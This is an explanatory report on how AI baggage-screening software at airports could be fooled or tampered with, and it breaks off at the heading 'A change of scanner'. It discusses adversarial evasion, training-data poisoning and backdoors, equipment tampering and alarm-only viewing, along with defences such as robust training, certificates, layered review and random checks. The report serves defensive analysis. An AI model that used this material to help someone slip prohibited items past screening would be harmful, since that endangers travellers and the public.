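# Deceiving and tampering with AI-based security screening at airports and other checkpoints

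## How automated baggage screening works and how it can be compromised

Airport security screening is the inspection of passengers and their belongings for weapons, explosives and other prohibited items before boarding. Cabin bags are inspected mainly with X-ray machines, and for most of these machines' history, human screeners have read every image. Two types of software now help them. An explosives detection system (EDS) raises an alarm for possible explosives, mainly based on the properties of the material. Automated prohibited items detection (APID) software marks guns, knives and similar objects, mainly based on their shape. Developers build APID software with machine learning, which means they fit a statistical model to a large number of example images instead of writing rules for what a knife looks like. Suppliers offer the same products for courthouses, prisons, museums and stadiums.

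Regulators have begun to approve systems in which the software also decides which images a person views. Anyone who could make this software fail would not have to get past a human screener, at least at the X-ray machine. How an attacker might deceive or tamper with the software has therefore become a practical question, and answering it starts with how an ordinary bag is screened.

### From the belt to release

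A belt carries the passenger's cabin bag into a tunnel, where X-rays pass through it and strike detectors on the far side. The Center for Adaptive Security Research and Applications (CASRA), a Swiss research organisation that works with airports and regulators, distinguishes older machines that show the bag from one viewpoint, newer ones that show it from two, and the most recent, which use computed tomography (CT). According to *Next major advance in checkpoint security*, by the manufacturer Smiths Detection, a checkpoint CT scanner spins around the bag and takes hundreds of images at slightly different angles, which a computer combines into a three-dimensional picture. The screener can rotate that picture and, as CASRA's *Science & Security* (2020) describes, step through it in slices to look inside an object.

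The colours on the screen are artificial. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that white means little or no material, and darker, more saturated colours mean higher density. The machine also uses the X-rays that get through to infer an atomic number for each part of the image, and sorts the parts into three material groups. Most explosives fall in the group with the lowest atomic numbers, but so do many ordinary belongings, which is one reason explosives alarms are so often false.

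Software then analyses the same data. According to Juergen Kappler of Smiths Detection, quoted in Bahic's trade-press article *Inside the Transformation of Airport X-Ray Screening*, conventional image-processing algorithms use density and effective atomic number to find explosives, while deep-learning models (neural networks with many layers) recognise weapons by shape and texture. This division is not strict, since Nuctech, another manufacturer, also feeds material properties from CT into its learned models. An EDS alarm highlights an area of the image. APID software usually draws a coloured box around the suspect object within a few seconds.

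The screener clears the bag or sends it to secondary search, where staff may open it or test it for traces of explosives. They release it once they have accounted for whatever prompted the search. At some checkpoints, the equipment automatically diverts a tray to secondary search when an alarm sounds, so the rest of the lane keeps moving.

Screeners rarely see real threats, and people who seldom meet a target become less inclined to report one, so they miss more of them. Many airports therefore use threat image projection (TIP), which inserts stored images of prohibited items into the images of real bags. TIP makes targets more frequent, gives screeners feedback they almost never get from real work, and lets the airport record how well they perform (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). Even with TIP and covert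 tests, in which authorised testers try to carry an item through unannounced, only about 2 to 4 per cent of images contain a target, according to *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022).

### How a detector learns, and when it raises an alarm

Developers usually build detectors by supervised learning, which *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), report AI 100-2 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes as a training stage followed by a deployment stage. People first collect images of bags with and without prohibited items and label where each item lies and what it is. The training algorithm runs these images through the model and computes a loss, a number that grows as the model's output departs from the labels. It then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce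 the loss. After many repetitions, the developers test the model on other images before using it on unlabelled bags. Most APID products use convolutional neural networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image and so can respond to a shape wherever it lies.

Collecting training images is slow and expensive. CASRA's *Report on Commercial AI Systems* (2023) cites suppliers who said that a new category of item takes hundreds if not thousands of images, and one who spoke of tens of thousands. A cheaper method is to merge pictures of weapons into separately recorded pictures of harmless bags. But merging can leave faint artefacts, and a model trained on such images may learn to find the artefacts instead of the weapons. It would then score well on a test that used the same merging process but perform badly at a checkpoint.

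None of the suppliers let their software keep learning while in operation. Nearly all bags are harmless, so a model that trained on daily traffic might learn never to raise an alarm, since that would be correct for almost every bag. Continuous learning would also invalidate certification, because the model in use would soon differ from the approved one. Most suppliers instead use feedback from the field to improve the software and release updates after any necessary recertification.

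A trained detector produces a score for each object it might mark, and the software raises an alarm when a score reaches a threshold *t*. The detection rate, *D*(*t*), is the share of bags with a prohibited item that raise an alarm, and the false alarm rate, *F*(*t*), is the share of harmless bags that do. Raising the threshold can lower both rates but cannot raise either. Suppose that at a low threshold the software flags 95 of every 100 bags with a weapon and 80 of every 1,000 harmless bags, while at a higher threshold it flags 85 and 20. The higher threshold removes three-quarters of the false alarms but misses ten more of every 100 bags with a weapon. A detection rate therefore means very little without the false alarm rate, because software that raised an alarm for every bag would have a detection rate of 100 per cent.

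The rarer prohibited items are, the smaller the share of alarms that are genuine. Suppose one bag in 10,000 contains a prohibited item, again an invented figure, and the software has a detection rate of 90 per cent and a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. A million bags would then produce 90 true alarms and 49,995 false ones, so about one alarm in 556 would be genuine. Huegli and colleagues simulated an EDS with a 75 per cent detection rate and a 9 per cent false alarm rate, and put explosives in 4.2 per cent of their images, a far higher rate than at any real checkpoint. Even then, only about 27 per cent of alarms would be genuine. Working screeners learn from long experience that nearly every bag is harmless, whether or not the software raises an alarm.

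### What suppliers say about performance

For its 2023 survey, CASRA contacted 16 suppliers and covered ten, using questionnaires and follow-up interviews. Two, Rapiscan and Smiths Detection, supplied no update, so their entries date from a 2021 round. The suppliers willing to give figures reported detection rates above 80 per cent, and often above 90, for almost all categories of item. False alarm rates ranged from nearly zero to 10 per cent, with an average below 5.

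Little public evidence supports those figures. The survey's published table gives numerical detection rates for two companies. Nuctech stated 85 to 98 per cent, with false alarms below 5 per cent. Rapiscan gave minimum rates between 80 and 90 per cent, depending on the category, with false alarms below 10 per cent. Smiths Detection called its detection rate high and at least comparable to that of human operators, and gave a false alarm rate below 10 per cent. These three entries do not establish an average false alarm rate below 5 per cent, so the summary presumably draws on answers that other suppliers did not want published.

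Readers also cannot rank the products, because each supplier chose its own test items and bags, and CASRA itself treats the detection rates as only a rough estimate. IDSS, an American manufacturer, used 4,000 real images of bags with prohibited items and 5,000 of harmless ones. Rapiscan mixed real and merged images in its tests of two-dimensional X-ray. Pangiam, a newer entrant, added tests by an outside laboratory and covert tests on a trial lane. Testing after installation also varied widely. Several companies considered an acceptance test at the airport unnecessary, one described a check of about half an hour with sample bags, and another usually took a day or two.

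Explosives detection has a longer but still sparse public record. For C2, a European standard for cabin-baggage EDS, Huegli and colleagues cite detection rates of 75 to 90 per cent and false alarm rates of 6 to 20 per cent. These figures cannot substitute for APID results because they describe a different task.

Much of the newer information on APID software concerns approvals. *Smiths Detection's automated prohibited items detector gains ECAC certification* (Bielby, 2026) reports that the European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), which runs a common evaluation process for screening equipment, certified Smiths Detection's product for use with one of the company's CT scanners. Certification shows that the product met the standard, but not by what margin. In Canada, the federal screening authority (CATSA) began collecting live data with an APID product at Toronto Pearson airport in December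 2025. CATSA's *Beyond the Checkpoint*, from June 2026, says the authority was still reviewing the data for detection performance and false alarms, and gives no rates. Manufacturers publish relative claims. Kappler, in Bahic's article, says that adding X-ray diffraction, a technique that identifies materials by their crystalline structure, can cut false alarms "by a factor of four to five" in fully automated configurations. Without the starting rate or the detection rate at the same setting, nobody outside the company can work out how many bags that represents. The 2023 figures may have changed considerably after three years of retraining.

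### Three ways of working

How much a given detection rate improves security depends on how staff use the software. In unaided viewing, a screener inspects every image without any marks, so detection depends on the screener alone. In assisted viewing, the screener still inspects every image, but the software marks suspicious objects. In CASRA's survey, most suppliers with a product in use said staff resolved its alarms either on the screen in this way or at the recheck station. An airport can also start in shadow mode, where the software runs on live bags but its alarms have no effect, as Pangiam's software did in 2023.

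In alarm-only viewing, the screener sees an image only if the software has raised an alarm, and every other bag goes on to its owner. The supplier SeeTrue called this "image on alarm only" in a company release that the news agency AAP carried in January 2026, and said that it combines APID software with a certified EDS. Both are necessary because the EDS covers explosives and the APID software covers weapons. SeeTrue's software is also used in the assisted arrangement. A July 2026 release, also carried by AAP, described its installation at checkpoint lanes at Indianapolis airport, with results shown on the operator's screen.

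The idea has a precedent in the screening of hold baggage, the suitcases carried beneath the cabin. CASRA explained in 2020 that hold baggage screeners mostly judge objects for which the explosives detection system (EDS) has already raised an alarm, deciding whether each is harmless or might be a bomb. Cabin baggage screening has been harder because the screener must also search the image. Passengers can also reach cabin bags during the flight, so guns and knives matter more there than in the hold, and an EDS does not detect them.

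Alarm-only viewing loses the chance that a screener will notice an item the software missed. Let *D* be the software's detection rate, *A* the probability that staff stop a bag with a prohibited item after an alarm, and *N* the probability that a screener notices the item when there has been no alarm. Assisted viewing stops a share *D* × *A* + (1 − *D*) × *N* of such bags, while alarm-only viewing stops *D* × *A*. The alarm-only share cannot exceed *D*, however skilled or diligent the screeners are.

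In ordinary traffic the loss may be small. With *D* and *A* both at 0.9 and *N* at 0.5 (invented values), assisted viewing stops 86 per cent of bags with a prohibited item and alarm-only viewing stops 81 per cent. But if an attacker finds a way to keep the software from raising an alarm for a particular bag, *D* is zero for that bag. The screener still has an even chance of noticing the item under assisted viewing, but has none under alarm-only viewing, because a bag that raises no alarm is released unless a random search or some other measure stops it.

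Supporters of alarm-only viewing can fairly reply that *N* may be much lower than a screener's unaided performance, because people who work with reliable software come to trust it when it raises no alarm. In the experiment by Huegli and colleagues, screeners missed most of the explosives that the simulated EDS had missed. An inattentive second look protects less than the formula's middle values suggest. Alarm-only viewing may also raise *A*, because with a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, a screener would view about one image in twenty and could spend longer on each. Whether alarm-only viewing is worthwhile depends on the actual values of *A* and *N*, and on how likely it is that somebody can deliberately reduce *D* to zero.

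An airport must separately decide what happens after an alarm. Staff can try to resolve it on the screen, or the lane can send the bag straight to a physical search. Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, compared these arrangements for explosives alarms and found that sending bags straight to a search improved detection but produced slightly more false alarms. The choice affects *A* but makes no difference for a bag that never raised an alarm.

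TIP, at least in its usual form, does not solve this problem either. It scores how screeners respond to images on their screens, so it does not measure what the software missed in bags that no screener viewed. To measure that, an airport has to test the software itself or have people inspect a sample of the bags it cleared.

### Three kinds of compromise

The NIST report defines terms for deliberate attacks on such systems. Vassilev and colleagues separate predictive AI, which assigns labels or numbers to new data and includes APID software, from generative AI, which produces text or images. They classify attacks by the stage of learning at which they occur and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge.

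The goals apply to a checkpoint with little change. An integrity violation makes the system produce the result the attacker wants, in this case a missing alarm. An availability attack stops people from relying on the system, for instance by causing so many false alarms that a lane becomes unworkable. A privacy compromise extracts information about the model or its training data, which does not get an item through by itself but may help someone prepare another attack. The capabilities include control over the training data, the model, the source code or the inputs to the finished model, and the ability to query the model and see its answers. Every passenger has limited control over the inputs, because whoever packs a bag determines what the scanner records. The other capabilities require access that passengers lack.

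A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond its responses, and a grey-box attacker falls in between. White-box attacks are useful to testers even when no real attacker could mount them, because they show how a system holds up in the worst case. NIST also counts as white-box the adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack around it.

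In an **evasion** attack, the attacker leaves a trained model unchanged and gives it an adversarial example, an input designed to make it err. In image research, the change is often so slight that people still recognise the object while the model misclassifies it. Much of that research alters digital images directly, which a passenger cannot do. An attack at a checkpoint would have to start with physical objects and still work after they are scanned. NIST calls such attacks physically realizable and cites demonstrations against face recognition and road-sign classifiers. It also reports that researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial detector of fraudulent sites had marked as uncertain. These were made with simple image edits rather than mathematical optimisation, which suggests that real attackers may not use the methods common in academic research.

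In **corruption of training**, or poisoning, the attacker inserts or alters training examples, or interferes with the model's parameters, so that the finished detector has a fault built in. Crude poisoning degrades the model generally, and ordinary performance tests will usually expose it. A backdoor is harder to find because the model fails only when a chosen signal is present. A test set without that signal would show good detection and false alarm rates. But a backdoor also demands a lot of the attacker. Vassilev and colleagues note that it is the only attack in the literature that requires control of both training data and later inputs. For baggage, that means influencing the supplier's development process and getting a bag to the checkpoint. Suppliers also freeze the model in operation, so nobody can retrain it simply by sending bags down the belt. Field images are used to train later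 versions, however, so checking new training data remains important.

**Tampering with equipment or software** does not require a weakness in machine learning. The attacker changes the scanner, program, image or alarm after a sound model has left the developer. The NIST report leaves such conventional cyberattacks to other taxonomies, though it counts malicious code that a supplier adds to a model as a form of poisoning. In practice, a fault that the model learned in training can be classed as poisoning, and one that someone introduced afterwards as tampering. The distinction matters for defence because training a more robust model does not stop an attacker from suppressing the scanner's alarms.

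Ordinary error, unlike all of these, is not deliberate. Every detector misses some items, and its detection rate measures how often it finds them across a test set. An attacker, however, can choose how to pack a bag. A model with a detection rate of 95 per cent may fail every time on one particular arrangement, and if the tests don't include that arrangement, the detection rate will not reflect the failure. If someone discovers a weakness by accident and then exploits it on purpose, the second miss is evasion, even if the two images look identical.

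Plain concealment, which is much older than the software, tries to keep an item from showing clearly in the image, so it hampers both people and software. An evasion attack may fool the software while leaving the item obvious to a trained person. Many APID products counter one form of concealment with a separate alarm for areas too dense to inspect, and the EDS and hand search provide further checks. Concealment and evasion can overlap, since a single arrangement can do some of both. The distinction matters most under alarm-only viewing, because a screener who views every image could still recognise an item the software missed, but if screeners see only the images that trigger an alarm, the attacker doesn't need to hide the item from human eyes.

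After a miss, investigators can run the stored image through a verified copy of the approved software to help determine which of these occurred. If that copy raises an alarm and the checkpoint did not, the installed equipment is suspect, because of either tampering or a malfunction. If the verified copy also raises no alarm but an experienced screener sees the item at once, the trained model is at fault, and further tests with similar bags may show whether the cause is a general weakness or an attack through evasion or a backdoor. If neither the software nor the screener finds anything, concealment is the more likely explanation. An intruder who altered the image before the system stored it would have corrupted this evidence too. Under alarm-only viewing, someone must also have a reason to retrieve the image of a bag that raised no alarm.

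## What theory says about deceiving detectors and about layers of security

### Why a high average does not limit the worst case

A detection rate is an average over test bags, but an attacker needs only one way of packing that the software misses. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, give one formula for the average case and one for the worst case. Ordinary training tries to lower the expected loss, E[*L*(*x*, *y*)], for an input *x* with correct label *y*. Robust training tries to lower E[max *L*(*x* + δ, *y*)], where δ is the permitted change to the input that increases the loss most. The ordinary loss can be close to zero while the worst-case loss is very large.

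In the simplest case, a detector computes a linear score. It multiplies each input, such as the brightness of one pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight, adds the results to get a score *w*·*x*, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Suppose the image has 10,000 inputs, the weights average 0.01 in size, and an attacker can shift each input by up to 0.02. An attacker who knows the sign of each weight can shift every input in the direction that lowers the score. Each shift lowers it by only 0.0002 on average, but together they lower it by 2.0. A bag that scored 1.0 above the threshold would no longer raise an alarm, though no input has changed by more than 2 per cent of the scale. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) make this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, noting that the total change in the score grows with the number of inputs while the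 largest change to any one input stays the same.

Random shifts of the same size nearly cancel out. If every weight has a size of exactly 0.01 and a coin toss decides whether each input goes up or down, the score typically moves by about 0.02, a hundredth of what the attacker achieves. Ordinary variation between bags therefore rarely exposes the weakness, so testing more ordinary bags does not help much. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten threes from sevens. It misclassified 1.6 per cent of ordinary images and 99 per cent of attacked ones. They also trained neural networks on images with random noise, but these still misclassified between 86 and 90 per cent of attacked digits. Adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked images with correct labels, reduced the error rate on attacked digits to 17.9 per cent.

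Some linear detectors are less fragile than this. With the threshold set at zero, the smallest change to an input *x* that flips the decision has length |*w*·*x*| / ‖*w*‖, where ‖*w*‖ is the length of the weight vector *w*. A small attack can therefore succeed when the score is small relative to the weights, which is the condition given in the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024). A detector whose scores lie far from the threshold resists small changes, and *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) cites experiments in which linear classifiers were not vulnerable to them.

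### What carries over to deep networks

The gap between average and worst case certainly carries over. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, describe a convolutional network that correctly classified 94.78 per cent of a standard set of small photographs. It got none right under an attack that could change each colour value by about 3 per cent of its range. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, prove that for most convolutional networks with random weights, one calculated step changes the answer, and that this step is about as short as possible. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, limits on how the layers' widths change, and smooth internal functions. It covers only untrained networks, whereas a checkpoint uses trained ones.

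Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation carries over less well. They argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly around any given image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this on networks built from many linear pieces. If the explanation held exactly, an image and its attacked version would lie on the same piece, but the line between them crossed many pieces, and the slopes along that line differed from the slope at the start by more than 250 per cent on average.

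There are competing explanations. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that the cause is superposition, meaning that a network stores more features than it has neurons, so features share neurons. Salvatore and colleagues found that the images a standard network confidently assigns to one class spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, while natural photographs of that class vary in only about 10 or 20, depending on the measure. As a result, almost any image is close to one that the network would confidently misclassify. Both papers say that researchers have reached no consensus on the cause.

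Researchers have not agreed on what causes these failures, so nobody can calculate from a detector's design how easily it will fail. Testers have to attack it and count the errors. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a detector classifies correctly under every permitted change, but testers can only try the attacks they know. As Salvatore and colleagues point out, the measured figure is therefore an upper limit, because a stronger attack may exist. More encouragingly, Goodfellow and colleagues note that a sufficiently large network can represent a function that resists small changes, which a simple linear model often cannot. Training will not necessarily find that function.

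### What X-rays leave out of the picture

All of this assumes an attacker who can set each input separately. A passenger can't. An X-ray image records attenuation, the weakening of the beam on its way through the bag:

*I* = *I*₀ · exp(−μ*x*)

Here *I*₀ is the intensity that enters the material, *I* is the intensity that reaches the detector, *x* is now the thickness of the material, and μ is a coefficient that depends on the material and the energy of the X-rays. If several objects lie in the path, their μ*x* values add up. A film of ink or dye is so thin that its μ*x* is practically zero, and exp(0) is 1, so the beam comes through unchanged. The X-ray image therefore doesn't show surface colour or print, including the printed patterns that researchers have used to fool ordinary cameras.

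The equation also limits the attacker, because matter added to a bag can only lower *I*. The attacker in the linear example had to push some inputs up and others down. With only downward shifts, and weights split evenly between positive and negative, the score can move by 1.0 instead of 2.0. A scanner with several viewpoints, or a CT scanner, is harder still to deceive, because one object has to produce the desired error from every angle at once.

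In another respect the small-change theory understates what an attacker can do, because researchers limit the change to one that a person would not notice. Nobody at a checkpoint has an unaltered version of the bag to compare, so a passenger can change the contents a great deal. The theory therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on the risk from real bags, which only physical tests can measure. None of these constraints apply to an intruder who alters the digital image after the scan.

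### The price of robustness

Training a detector to resist attacks may make it less accurate on ordinary inputs, which is one reason a supplier might not train every product that way. Tsipras and colleagues proved that this trade-off is unavoidable in an artificial task with two classes. In their task, one strong feature matches the correct label 95 per cent of the time. Many weak features are each only slightly correlated with the correct label, but their average is right more than 99 per cent of the time. The attacker cannot alter the strong feature enough to matter, but can shift every weak feature just enough to correlate it with the wrong label instead.

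The proof depends on two situations that look identical to the classifier. In both, the weak features contradict the strong one, but the strong feature is wrong in the ordinary example and right in the attacked one. A classifier that relies on the weak features gets the ordinary case right and the attacked case wrong, and the attacked case is 19 times as common (95 to 5). Any classifier with 99 per cent ordinary accuracy can therefore have at most 19 per cent robust accuracy, and one with 96 per cent can have at most 76 per cent. Using the strong feature alone gives 95 per cent on both measures. More data would not help, because the conflict lies in the task itself.

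Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) reply in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real images are not like this. In four standard image collections, they measured the distance between each image and the nearest one of another class. Apart from a few duplicates and noisy examples, this distance was at least three times the size of the changes that attackers usually make in experiments. They then proved that whenever classes are separated by more than twice the permitted change, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. They conclude that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" and blame current training methods.

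The reply makes a convincing case that such a classifier is possible in principle, but it doesn't give suppliers a way to train one. Yang and colleagues also didn't measure X-ray images, where a bag with a weapon and the same bag without it may differ in only a small part of the picture. Other papers explain the tradeoff differently. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) shows that adversarial training can increase ordinary error because data are limited, even when a perfect robust solution exists. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) attributes the tradeoff to the usual definition of robustness, which requires the same output everywhere near an example even where the correct probabilities change.

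Theorists are still studying how much ordinary accuracy a classifier loses when it is trained to resist attacks. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, in a simple statistical setting, a fixed loss can remain even with unlimited data, though in some cases it disappears. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) recounts an earlier proof that as the permitted change to the input shrinks to zero, adversarial training converges to one of the classifiers with the best possible ordinary accuracy. The loss therefore depends on how strong an attack the defender prepares for.

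In practice, robust models have nearly always been less accurate on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with conventionally trained ones of the same or a similar architecture on four tests. The robust models' ordinary accuracy was on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points lower, depending on the test, and only two were more accurate than their counterparts. About half of the comparisons used a similar architecture because no figure existed for the exact one, and the newest model dates from 2024. All the tests used photographs, so the figures cannot be applied to baggage.

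Whether it is worth finding fewer items ordinarily to find more under attack depends on how many carriers of prohibited items attack the software. Suppose one detector finds 90 per cent of items ordinarily and 30 per cent under attack, while a robust version finds 85 and 60 per cent at the same false alarm rate. The robust version finds more items overall only if more than one carrier in seven uses the attack. The actual share may be lower, since most people stopped with a knife probably forgot they had it. The robust version could still be the better choice, because a simple count of items treats all carriers as equal, and someone who has prepared an attack on the software is likely to be far more dangerous than someone who forgot a knife.

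### What a certified guarantee covers

Some defences come with a mathematical proof, which researchers call a certificate. For a given input, it guarantees that no change smaller than a stated radius will alter the model's answer, whatever method the attacker uses. This is stronger than withstanding a list of known attacks. These certificates are unrelated to regulators' certification of equipment.

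One way to obtain such a guarantee is randomized smoothing, which Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, describe among others. The software makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, and takes the most common answer. If *a* is a cautious low estimate of how often that answer occurs and *b* a cautious high estimate for the runner-up, the radius is

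*r* = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(*a*) − Φ⁻¹(*b*)]

where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ at 0.25, *a* at 0.9 and *b* at 0.1, the radius is about 0.32. The distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In the linear example, 10,000 shifts of 0.02 have a combined length of 2.0, so this certificate would not cover them. It would cover a uniform shift of about 0.003 per input.

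The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the answer is correct. Cullen and colleagues stress that an attacked image can have a certificate too, which proves only that the wrong answer is stable. Software that cleared every bag would have a certificate of unlimited radius, because its answer would never change. A radius measured in pixel values usually doesn't cover rotating or moving an object, which can change many pixels a great deal, and it doesn't protect against a backdoor. Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can guide an attacker towards inputs that make the model fail, so only people with trusted access to the model should see them.

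They fear that the word "guarantee" will lead users to drop other precautions, though they also consider the fair counterargument that partial protection is better than none. Certificates are probably most useful in the laboratory, where testers know what is in every bag and can count the images that the software both classifies correctly and certifies. The share of such images is a lower limit on robust accuracy for the kind of change covered, subject to a small statistical error in smoothing. Accuracy under known attacks gives an upper limit.

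### Layers that fail together

Since no method makes the software reliable alone, a checkpoint needs several layers of security. Suppose, in an invented example, that the software normally misses 10 per cent of prohibited items, but misses 70 per cent under attack. Staff find the item after every alarm. A person who views images of bags the software has cleared catches 80 per cent of the prohibited items in them, with or without an attack.

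| Who views the bags that the software cleared | Items missed, ordinarily | Items missed, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10% | 70% |
| A person views a random tenth | 9.2% | 64.4% |
| A person views every image | 2% | 14% |

When a person views everything, misses fall to a fifth of the software's own figure, from 10 to 2 per cent in one case and from 70 to 14 per cent in the other. When people view only a random tenth, they stop just 8 per cent of the items the software misses (0.1 × 0.8), so a small random review is a weak way to catch items.

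It is also a slow way to measure the software. With one prohibited item in every 10,000 bags, as in the earlier example, the software ordinarily misses 10 items in a million bags. Reviewers would see one of those items and have a four-in-five chance of finding it. A single attacker could easily get through without showing up in these figures.

The table assumes that the layers fail independently, which is probably wrong because some images are hard for everyone. Suppose that the software misses 2 per cent and a person 12 per cent of nine-tenths of items, but they miss 82 and 92 per cent of the remaining tenth. Their overall miss rates are still 10 and 20 per cent, but together they now miss 7.8 per cent of items instead of 2, nearly all of them from the difficult tenth. Separate tests of the software and the screeners would give the same results in both cases. To tell the cases apart, an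 airport has to test how often people find the items that the software missed.

An attack can increase or reduce the overlap between the software's misses and the screener's. If it affects only the software and leaves the item clearly visible, the screener may still catch 80 per cent. If it also makes the image hard to read and the screener catches 40 per cent, joint misses rise from 14 to 42 per cent. Research on photographs gives some reason to expect overlap. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that people also misjudged many of the attacked images that fooled the most robust model of its time. Overlap can also arise when a screener trusts software that raises no alarm.

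Adding a second program may help less than its detection rate suggests. Goodfellow and colleagues found that examples made to fool one network often fooled another. Attacks prepared against their adversarially trained network caused the conventional one to misclassify 40.9 per cent of images, while attacks prepared against the conventional network caused the adversarially trained one to misclassify 19.6 per cent. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that models trained on similar data come to rely on the same weak features, so shifting those features misleads them all. A layer that uses different evidence, such as opening the bag, should share fewer failures with the software.

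### Random checks and attackers who watch

Random checks have an advantage that the table leaves out. An attacker can study the software and prepare for it, but cannot prepare a bag to avoid selection by a properly random draw. Security games model this kind of advantage. In the usual form, the Stackelberg game, the defender commits to a random schedule. The attacker observes how often each target is guarded, but not which targets will be guarded on a given day, and chooses the best response.

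Suppose one patrol has to protect two terminals. A successful attack is worth 3 to the attacker at terminal A and 1 at terminal B, and a failed one is worth nothing. If the patrol always guards A, the attacker goes to B and gains 1. If it divides its time equally, the attacker goes to A and gains 1.5 on average. The best schedule is random but weighted towards A, the more valuable target. If the patrol spends three-quarters of its time there, the attacker gains 0.75 on average whichever terminal it chooses.

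Los Angeles airport put the idea into practice in 2007 with a program named ARMOR. According to *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016), it randomised the checkpoints on roads into the airport and the routes of dog patrols in the terminals, but did not schedule bag screening. *AI for Social Impact* (2020), an account from the research programme behind ARMOR, reports that the police kept using it for ten years after internal evaluations, and that seizures of firearms and drugs rose significantly after its introduction. It also acknowledges that attacks are too rare for a direct test. Better-placed checks would increase seizures, but so would more smuggling, and seizure figures do not measure how many attacks were deterred.

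The same reasoning applies to alarm-only viewing. Let *s* be the chance of being stopped, *G* the attacker's gain from success and *C* the attacker's loss from being caught. An attack is worthwhile on average only if (1 − *s*)*G* is greater than *sC*, so the checks deter when *s* exceeds *G*/(*G* + *C*). For an attacker who minds capture twice as much as they value success, that threshold is one-third. In the invented example, the software under attack stops 30 per cent of items, and a random review of a tenth of cleared bags raises that to 35.6 per cent. This is above one-third, so even a review that catches very little could change the attacker's decision.

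This result depends heavily on what the attacker knows and wants. Anyone can watch a road checkpoint, but a passenger cannot see how often someone elsewhere reviews cleared images, and may guess far too low. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) acknowledges "legitimate concerns" about whether the model always fits, and gives an example in which the defender's best commitment differs from the equilibrium of a game without commitment. People also calculate badly, and *Human-Agent Decision-making* reports experiments in which defenders did better when they modelled attackers as imperfectly rational. The hardest case is an attacker who does not fear capture at all. *C* is then zero, and no rate of checking below 100% deters them. The random review then helps only by raising the chance of a stop by 5.6 percentage points.

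## Laboratory tests of how X-ray detectors fail

Most laboratory tests of X-ray detectors measure how well the software performs on crowded bags, items at awkward angles and images from unfamiliar scanners, with no attacker involved. A weakness in one of these areas may be enough for a smuggler to get an item through.

Nearly all the tests report mean average precision (mAP). For each object it finds, a detector draws a box, names the item and gives a confidence score. A detection usually counts as correct if the name is right and the box matches the true one closely enough, meaning that the area the two boxes share is at least half of the total area they cover. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real items that the detector finds. Accepting less confident detections raises recall but usually lowers precision. The average precision for one category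 of item combines the two:

AP = ∫₀¹ *p*(*r*) d*r*

Here *p*(*r*) is the precision when recall is *r*. The mAP is the mean of the average precision over all categories, given here on a scale from 0 to 100. A stricter version averages the mAP over required overlaps from 50 to 95 per cent.

### Crowded bags and hidden items

Published scores are hard to compare because research groups split and score the same images differently. Cani, Diou and colleagues (2025), in *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques*, therefore tested ten detectors the same way on six public image collections. The detectors' mean average precision (mAP), averaged over the collections, ranged from 73.4 to 82.6, and no type of detector was best on every collection.

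The OPIXray dataset sorts X-ray images of knives and scissors by how much other objects cover them. All ten detectors did worse on the most heavily covered items than on the least covered, but only by 1.2 to 4.9 points. Deliberate hiding had a larger effect in PIDray, a dataset from airport, subway and railway checkpoints, where scores for hidden items were 10.9 to 20.0 points lower than for images with a single prohibited item. Scores for images with several prohibited items were at most 4.6 points lower. The hidden items are examples of plain concealment, since nobody had designed them to defeat a particular model.

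Cani and colleagues also tested three add-on components that other researchers had designed for X-ray images, including one meant to deal with overlap. Each made the detector worse on all six collections. Cani and colleagues suspect that the components work badly with a newer detector because they were designed for older ones. A supplier therefore cannot assume that a published improvement will also help a different model.

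All these images show the bag from only one angle, which may hide an item's usual outline. According to *Can a Second-View Image Be a Language?* (2025), human operators routinely compare a top view with a side view to resolve such cases. Checkpoints with several views may therefore do better than these results suggest.

### A change of scanner

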